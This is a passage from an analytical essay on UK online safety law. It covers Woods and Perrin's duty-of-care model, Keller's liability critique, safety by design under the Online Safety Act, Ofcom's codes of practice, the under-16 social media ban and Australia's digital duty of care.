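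The Convention binds states, so a platform's own decisions do not automatically fall under it. In *Appleby v UK*, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when the owner of a shopping centre barred protesters from handing out leaflets. If the State requires a platform to act, a court may treat the act as the State's. Woods admits that this is hard to judge under the duty she proposes, because the duty requires a platform to act but lets it choose the measures.

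She then applies the test to the four stages of communication. At *creation*, she doubts that removing like counts interferes with speech at all. At *dissemination*, freedom of speech does not include a right to the largest possible audience, although the platform may have its own right to choose what it promotes. At *engagement*, a blocked user has no right to reach someone who does not want to listen. Free speech concerns are greatest at *deletion*, where she expects fair procedures and appeals for both the complainant and the person who posted.

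Suppose a regulator required a platform to remove its reshare button to slow disinformation. Woods considers this an insignificant intrusion, if it is one at all, because people could still copy and paste, and slowing them down may help them form their own opinions. Her reasoning is sound for a single user and a single post, but across a whole platform the change would slow accurate news and protest as much as lies. It would matter most to people with few followers, who depend on others to share their posts. The regulator would need evidence that the reduction in disinformation justified these effects.

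A prompt before posting is easier to defend than removing a comment. Instagram introduced a feature that detects possibly hurtful comments and invites the writer to reconsider. The software has to judge content, and Woods cites a UN expert's warning that algorithms cannot detect irony or evaluate cultural context. But the writer can ignore the prompt and post the comment anyway, so a mistake by the software causes only brief irritation.

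An upload filter stops material before anyone sees it, which Woods regards as more severe than taking it down later. In *SABAM v Netlog*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order to filter everything that all users stored, with no time limit. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, it allowed automated searches for copies, or near copies, of material that a court had found unlawful. Woods argues that a filter matching uploads against known images of child sexual abuse can be justified if it analyses nothing else and gives the operator no access to other data. The aim is exceptionally strong, and the original decision that an image was illegal protects against mistakes, though less so as the filter moves away from exact matches.

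Woods's argument holds only for lists of abuse images that someone independent has checked. Keller reports that some widely used lists include legal pornography that breaks platforms' rules, and that companies add entries that no court or regulator reviews. Even a perfect match to such a list therefore does not prove that an image is illegal.

Woods concludes that all these kinds of measure could be acceptable, depending on the context and the safeguards. Human rights law therefore does not rule out a duty of care, but each requirement in a regulator's code would still need its own justification.

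### Keller and the problem of liability

Keller has some sympathy for systemic duties. She accepts that any system handling so many posts will sometimes fail, and she thinks a good regulator can consider people a court never hears from. Her main concern is how the new duty would affect ordinary lawsuits. Woods and Perrin had touched on this problem when they asked whether a host that looks for harmful posts might lose its immunity.

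A platform might start searching for illegal posts to satisfy the regulator but miss a defamatory one. The victim could then sue, arguing that the company controls its service as an editor does, because it reviews and removes posts. The company would reply that the law required it to. A ruling for the victim would make the company liable under one law because it had complied with another, while a ruling for the company would deprive victims of an argument that sometimes works now. In the Estonian litigation behind *Delfi*, the claimant successfully used the site's word filter as evidence of control. Using one filter can also lead to orders for more filtering. In *Mosley v Google*, the claimant argued successfully that Google might have to filter his images because it already filtered images of child abuse.

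Keller expected lawmakers either to ignore the problem or to give immunity only to platforms that met the duty. The second option would let claimants argue in each case that the platform had fallen short, and one successful claim could encourage others from the same period.

She also compared a prescriptive duty, which lists the required measures, with a flexible one. A prescriptive duty gives companies certainty, but regulators would soon run out of accurate filters to require. Less accurate filters cannot reliably distinguish terrorist propaganda from a news report that shows it. Under a flexible duty, companies would probably enforce their own terms of service, which often prohibit more than the law does because broad rules cost less to apply. Companies would then remove more lawful speech, and the public would have less chance to challenge the rules they used.

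Woods can answer much of the point about liability. Keller assumes that platforms must monitor proactively and that their immunity depends on compliance. Woods and Perrin proposed neither, and their scheme gives individuals no right to sue for breach of the duty. Many design changes also tell a company nothing about particular posts. Hiding like counts, for example, does not alert it to a libel. For companies that do search for harmful material, Woods and Perrin suggested that Parliament could add a "good Samaritan" defence after Brexit. That would protect the companies but put claimants at some disadvantage, a trade-off that Keller wanted lawmakers to acknowledge openly.

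Her concern about terms of service is harder to answer, because Woods's duty is deliberately flexible. A company might tighten its rules to please the regulator and then remove a lawful post. The user might have no human rights claim against the regulator, which did not order the removal, or against the company, which as a private body is not directly bound by Article 10. The user would then have to rely on the company's own appeals process.

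## Safety by design and what the Online Safety Act kept

### A purpose without a definition

The Online Safety Act begins with a statement of purpose. Under section 1(3), the Act's duties aim to make services "safe by design", protect children to a higher standard than adults, protect users' free expression and privacy, and make services transparent and accountable. The government added the clause in July 2023 under cross-party pressure in the House of Lords, but Parliament never defined "safe by design". Woods tried to work out what it means in her autumn 2024 explainer for the Online Safety Act Network.

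Woods accepts that section 1(3) creates no duty of its own, but she treats it as a benchmark for the duties elsewhere in the Act. She cites *Quintavalle*, in which the judges read disputed provisions in light of Parliament's purpose, and a speech by the minister, Lord Parkinson, who told peers that this was "not just a content Bill". The speech is weaker support than she suggests, because Parkinson also said that the clause introduced no new concepts and only summarised the rest of the Bill. A company could therefore reply that it satisfies section 1(3) whenever it meets the detailed duties. A court might use the clause to choose between two plausible readings of a duty, but it probably could not use the clause to create a duty that Parliament left out.

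### Lessons from privacy, security and product safety

Other fields have used similar phrases for longer. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, introduced privacy by design, which asks developers to build privacy into a product's structure and default settings instead of adding it afterwards. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, makes part of this law. An organisation must protect personal data both when deciding how to process it and while processing it, and by default may process only the data each purpose needs. Cost and technical feasibility limit what it has to do.

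Woods thinks safety should have the same standing as privacy. A company may argue about what the law requires to protect privacy, but it may not sacrifice privacy for convenience or profit. She also wants to reclaim the word "proactive", which has come to suggest upload filters in internet regulation. In privacy by design, it refers to product choices, most of which have nothing to do with particular content.

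Security specialists agree that security by design is important but not on what it requires. Woods adopts their attention to a product's whole life, from first design to retirement, and their practice of red-teaming, in which testers attack a product before release to find its weaknesses. A platform's testers could ask how a violent ex-partner would use a new location feature. Such tests can expose a design team's assumptions about who its users are. Product safety law likewise requires producers to test samples and keep a register of complaints. Woods complains that online companies have a strong incentive to release the minimum viable product and use their customers as "lab rats".

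She concludes from these models that a company should first reduce hazards, then manage those that remain, and remedy harm only as a last resort. For example, when a child is live streaming, a platform could reduce the hazard by stopping strangers from sending gifts or comments, which removes one way for a predator to make contact. It could manage the hazard by allowing gifts and comments but paying moderators to watch for trouble. Or it could wait until the child reports someone and then ban the account, which is a remedy.

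Woods put the order more strictly in March 2026, when she told MPs that a company should move on to managing a hazard only after it has exhausted the possibility of designing it out (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Social media age restrictions*, 2026). Taken alone, that would demand too much, because a company can design out almost any hazard by removing the feature that creates it. Woods is more careful in the explainer, where she doubts that the Act requires safety at all costs, given its emphasis on proportionality.

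Her order of response also explains why she doubts the measures companies announce most often. Blocking and muting tools leave users to protect themselves. Moderators start work after someone has posted, and the product may make their job harder, for example by rewarding the sensational posts they then have to remove. A company may adopt age checks late to avoid revisiting other design choices, and Woods writes that "safety through exclusion of vulnerable groups is insufficient". She doesn't oppose any of these measures, and she accepts that a good design will still leave problems for moderators, but she thinks none of them is enough to make a service safe by design.

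Woods thinks risk assessment should involve testing the product rather than just imagining what might go wrong. Companies should test during development, before release and whenever they change the product, and should keep testing even if they change nothing. Sometimes the right response is to abandon a launch. Her example is TikTok Lite, whose scheme to reward people for watching videos raised problems under the EU's Digital Services Act. The example does not fit well, since TikTok withdrew the scheme only after launching it in France and Spain.

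Woods thinks safety by design concerns both the process and the finished product, but she offers no measure of an adequate result. "Safe" probably refers only to the harms the Act identifies, and she is unsure how much risk is acceptable. She also doesn't settle whether a company must only remove hazards or also add features that improve conversation. Anonymity is particularly difficult because it protects some users and exposes others to abuse. These uncertainties are harder for a company facing a fine than for a designer, and Woods told MPs in March that writing down some principles might help.

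### One duty or several

Woods and her colleagues had asked for a single duty covering foreseeable harm from the whole service. The Act instead has several "duties of care", most of which concern particular kinds of content.

Every user-to-user service, meaning one where people can encounter what other users post, must assess the risk of illegal content. It must then take proportionate measures, in its design or operation, to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content and to reduce the risk that anyone uses the service to commit the offences concerned. It must also swiftly take down any illegal content it knows about.

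Services that children are likely to use have further duties. They must prevent children from encountering pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. To do this, they must use highly effective age checks unless they ban such material for everyone. They must also protect children at risk from other material, such as bullying and violent content. In late 2022, the government dropped similar duties on lawful content harmful to adults. The largest services must instead offer adults tools for seeing less of certain material.

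| | Carnegie model, 2019 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | One, covering harm from the operation or use of the service | Several, mostly about illegal content or content harmful to children |
| Effort required | Whatever is "reasonably practicable" | "Proportionate" measures |
| Lawful content and adults | Within the general duty | Mainly user tools, on the largest services |
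| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of global turnover | £18 million or 10% of global revenue |
| New right to sue | No | No |
| Super-complaints | Yes | Yes |

The Online Safety Act kept much of the Carnegie model. Companies must assess risks under Ofcom's supervision, and the Act lists the design of features and algorithms among the areas where companies may have to act. The fines are higher than Woods and Perrin proposed. The Act probably requires less effort from companies, though, because its "proportionate" standard does not favour safety in the way their "reasonably practicable" standard does.

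While the Bill was in the Commons, Woods told MPs that a separate risk assessment for each type of content is circular, because it assumes that a company knows what content it will have before it assesses the risk (Hansard, 2022). A company builds its share button and its recommender before any content passes through them. She wanted one overarching assessment that would start from what the system does and lead to proportionate changes, such as adding friction at an earlier stage.

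The circularity is less serious than she suggested. The Act names the offences and the harmful content in advance, so a company can consider how a new messaging feature might help a fraudster before anyone uses it. Separate assessments fail more clearly when a harm fits none of the categories. An app might keep a 13-year-old awake until three in the morning with an endless supply of harmless videos. The Act requires companies to consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay, but its safety duties concern harmful content, and there may be none. Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights and advises the Network alongside Woods, told the same committee of MPs that campaigners thought they had secured provisions on addiction.

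The Act's list of categories leaves other gaps. Woods observes in the explainer that misinformation falls outside the Act unless it is illegal or harmful to children. An adult who is repeatedly recommended lawful posts about self-harm gets, at most, a tool for seeing fewer of them.

### The case for narrower duties

A general duty would close these gaps but make the law somewhat less certain. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, argues that people subject to regulation must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them. Uncertainty affects users as well as companies, because a platform unsure of its duties may remove too much content, as Keller also warned.

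He also objects to designing the law around large social media companies. The government's impact assessment estimated that 25,000 UK providers would fall within the Act and that 80% had fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a model railway forum has no recommender system to redesign and no compliance department to interpret an open-ended duty.

Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the 2019 White Paper, took the opposite view before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026. He said Woods and Perrin had persuaded him to choose principles over a list of dos and don'ts, because such a list goes out of date almost immediately.

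Smith is right that a company should not have to guess what will get it fined, but that is an argument for precise rules, which can also govern design. "Do not let strangers comment on a child's live stream" is at least as clear as a duty to identify content that encourages self-harm, and a company can follow it without judging what anyone says. A broad duty backed by specific design rules would meet much of his concern about certainty. It would still be hard to decide which harms justify a rule, and small forums would still need an exemption or something close to one.

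### Ofcom's codes

Ofcom's codes of practice set out the detail of the Act's duties. A company may meet its duties in its own way, but the Act treats it as compliant if it follows the relevant code. It therefore has little legal reason to deal with a hazard the code omits. Kidron gave MPs the example of live streaming, which Ofcom recognised as a risk but had left out of its code. Woods added that Ofcom had since consulted on limiting how audiences interact with children who stream, but not on limiting live streaming itself.

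Campaigners had objected to this approach from the start. Twenty-three organisations and experts warned in the Online Safety Act Network's *Ofcom’s Illegal Harms Consultation* (2024) that the approach would greatly reduce the regime's effectiveness in its early years. The post that accompanied Woods's explainer noted that Ofcom's consultations had said little explicitly about how services could become safe by design. The following February, the 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025) listed features that Ofcom's measures did not cover, despite evidence that these features contributed to harm. In April, a coalition statement from the 5Rights Foundation (2025), which Walsh signed, accused Ofcom of standardising current practice.

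If that accusation is fair, the codes can bring careless companies up to the level of their competitors but cannot make the best companies safer. Ofcom's need for evidence may explain part of the problem, since a measure that companies already use is easier to study than one nobody has tried. Woods and Perrin had hoped the precautionary principle would help with this difficulty.

Woods told the Lords committee on 3 November 2026 that she had made assumptions, "which perhaps proved unfounded", about how far the regulator would go without an explicit steer in the legislation. The codes concentrate on effective takedown and age verification, two things the Act specifically mentions. A regulator open to legal challenge will naturally prefer the parts of a statute that specify what it should do, and section 1(3) specifies very little.

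The committee's chair had begun by citing an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. Wright suggested that the harms might be multiplying while regulation kept pace, but that explanation would fit almost any disappointing result. Woods thought the regime was still hard to judge because the codes had arrived late and enforcement had only just begun. She wanted to keep the present approach and warned that an entirely new law would give companies a reason to stop complying with the current one.

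In written evidence that Smith quotes, Ofcom answered the complaint that it is slow by telling the Lords committee that it must consult, base its decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that Ofcom now has 450 staff working on online safety, has spent a year and a half writing codes, and cannot enforce a code that does not exist. Both points explain the delay better than they explain what Ofcom chose to put in the codes.

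The government has been more supportive of the principle of safety by design. In July 2025 it named this as one of its four priorities for the Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Network has since proposed its own safety by design code of practice, and in January 2026 it published a ten-point plan for strengthening the Act. When a parliamentarian asked about the plan, the minister Narayan (2026) replied in a written answer, *Internet*, that the government regularly engages with civil society to keep its policy based on evidence.

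The latest changes to the codes emphasise detection. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament on 16 November that Ofcom would recommend matching uploads against databases of known child abuse images and using software to find new ones. It would also recommend that platforms ban users who share such material and remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. These measures are compatible with Woods's argument but do little to advance it, since most apply after someone has created or uploaded the material.

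### The ban on social media for under-16s

On 15 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that the UK would follow Australia in banning social media for children under 16. Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* reports that a minister told MPs that nine in ten parents who answered the government's consultation wanted an outright ban, as did three-quarters of those in a large representative survey. The ban's exact scope is still uncertain. Smith reports that a minister described the platforms it would cover as those that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. Smith also reports a later suggestion that the ban might include online marketplaces with messaging.

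Woods's warning about safety through exclusion was about age checks, and she wrote it before the announcement. She addressed a ban directly at the March hearing. Her main concern was that it would draw attention away from enforcing the Act, and she said she would prefer to make at least some products safer for all ages. She said adults are not "bulletproof" either. If the general standard were higher, protections for teenagers would decrease gradually instead of dropping sharply at 16.

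She also saw a problem with the scope of Australia's ban, which left out WhatsApp and many games, partly to avoid restricting speech too much. Children could move to these services, which they already used and which had some of the same problems. She argued that even a narrow ban could be disproportionate if it restricted speech without protecting children.

Another critic, Nash (2026), warned in *Is banning under-16s from social media protection or exclusion?* that a ban could cut teenagers off from news, learning and support just as the UK prepares to let 16-year-olds vote. A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Kim Sylwander of the London School of Economics told MPs that 82% of children aged 10 to 12 already use social media in some way, despite platforms' minimum age of 13.

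Kidron reached a different conclusion from Woods. She said she had never supported a ban but would vote for one, because parents were desperate and the government had failed to enforce existing law. She really wanted companies to have access to children only if they met certain requirements. Woods likewise mentioned, as one of several possible kinds of ban, taking a product off the market until its maker proves it safe. A conditional ban would fit safety by design much better than a fixed age limit, because a company could win back its young users by making the product safer, whereas under a fixed limit it would gain nothing with under-16s by doing so.

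### AI services and Australia's duty of care

Woods has said little about AI in these texts. The explainer uses early generative models, which produce text or images, to illustrate the problem of retiring an unsafe product. She asks whether anyone can withdraw such a model once a developer has released it openly. The warnings about companion chatbots at the March hearing came from Kidron, who called the chatbots an emergency. In a piece published by Check My Ads, the Network called for AI companies to answer for the harm their products cause. Smith notes that Parliament has already given ministers power to extend the Act to illegal content generated by AI.

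Australia has moved towards the model Woods helped to develop. Its eSafety Commissioner has promoted safety by design since 2018, and the Online Safety Act Network recommended a duty of care in its *Response to the Australian Government’s Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*. The Australian Parliament passed a "digital duty of care" on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Australia restricted children's accounts before it legislated for a general duty, while the UK is doing the reverse.

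Only early results of the Australian restrictions are available. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, told MPs in March that platforms had deactivated or restricted 4.7 million accounts within two days. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, which means many must have had more than one account, and the total does not show how many stopped using social media. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University is leading a study that will follow about 4,100 children and their parents for several years, measuring anxiety, depression, exposure to harm and family conflict. If the new duty changes the platforms during that time, his team will have trouble separating its effects from those of the age limit.
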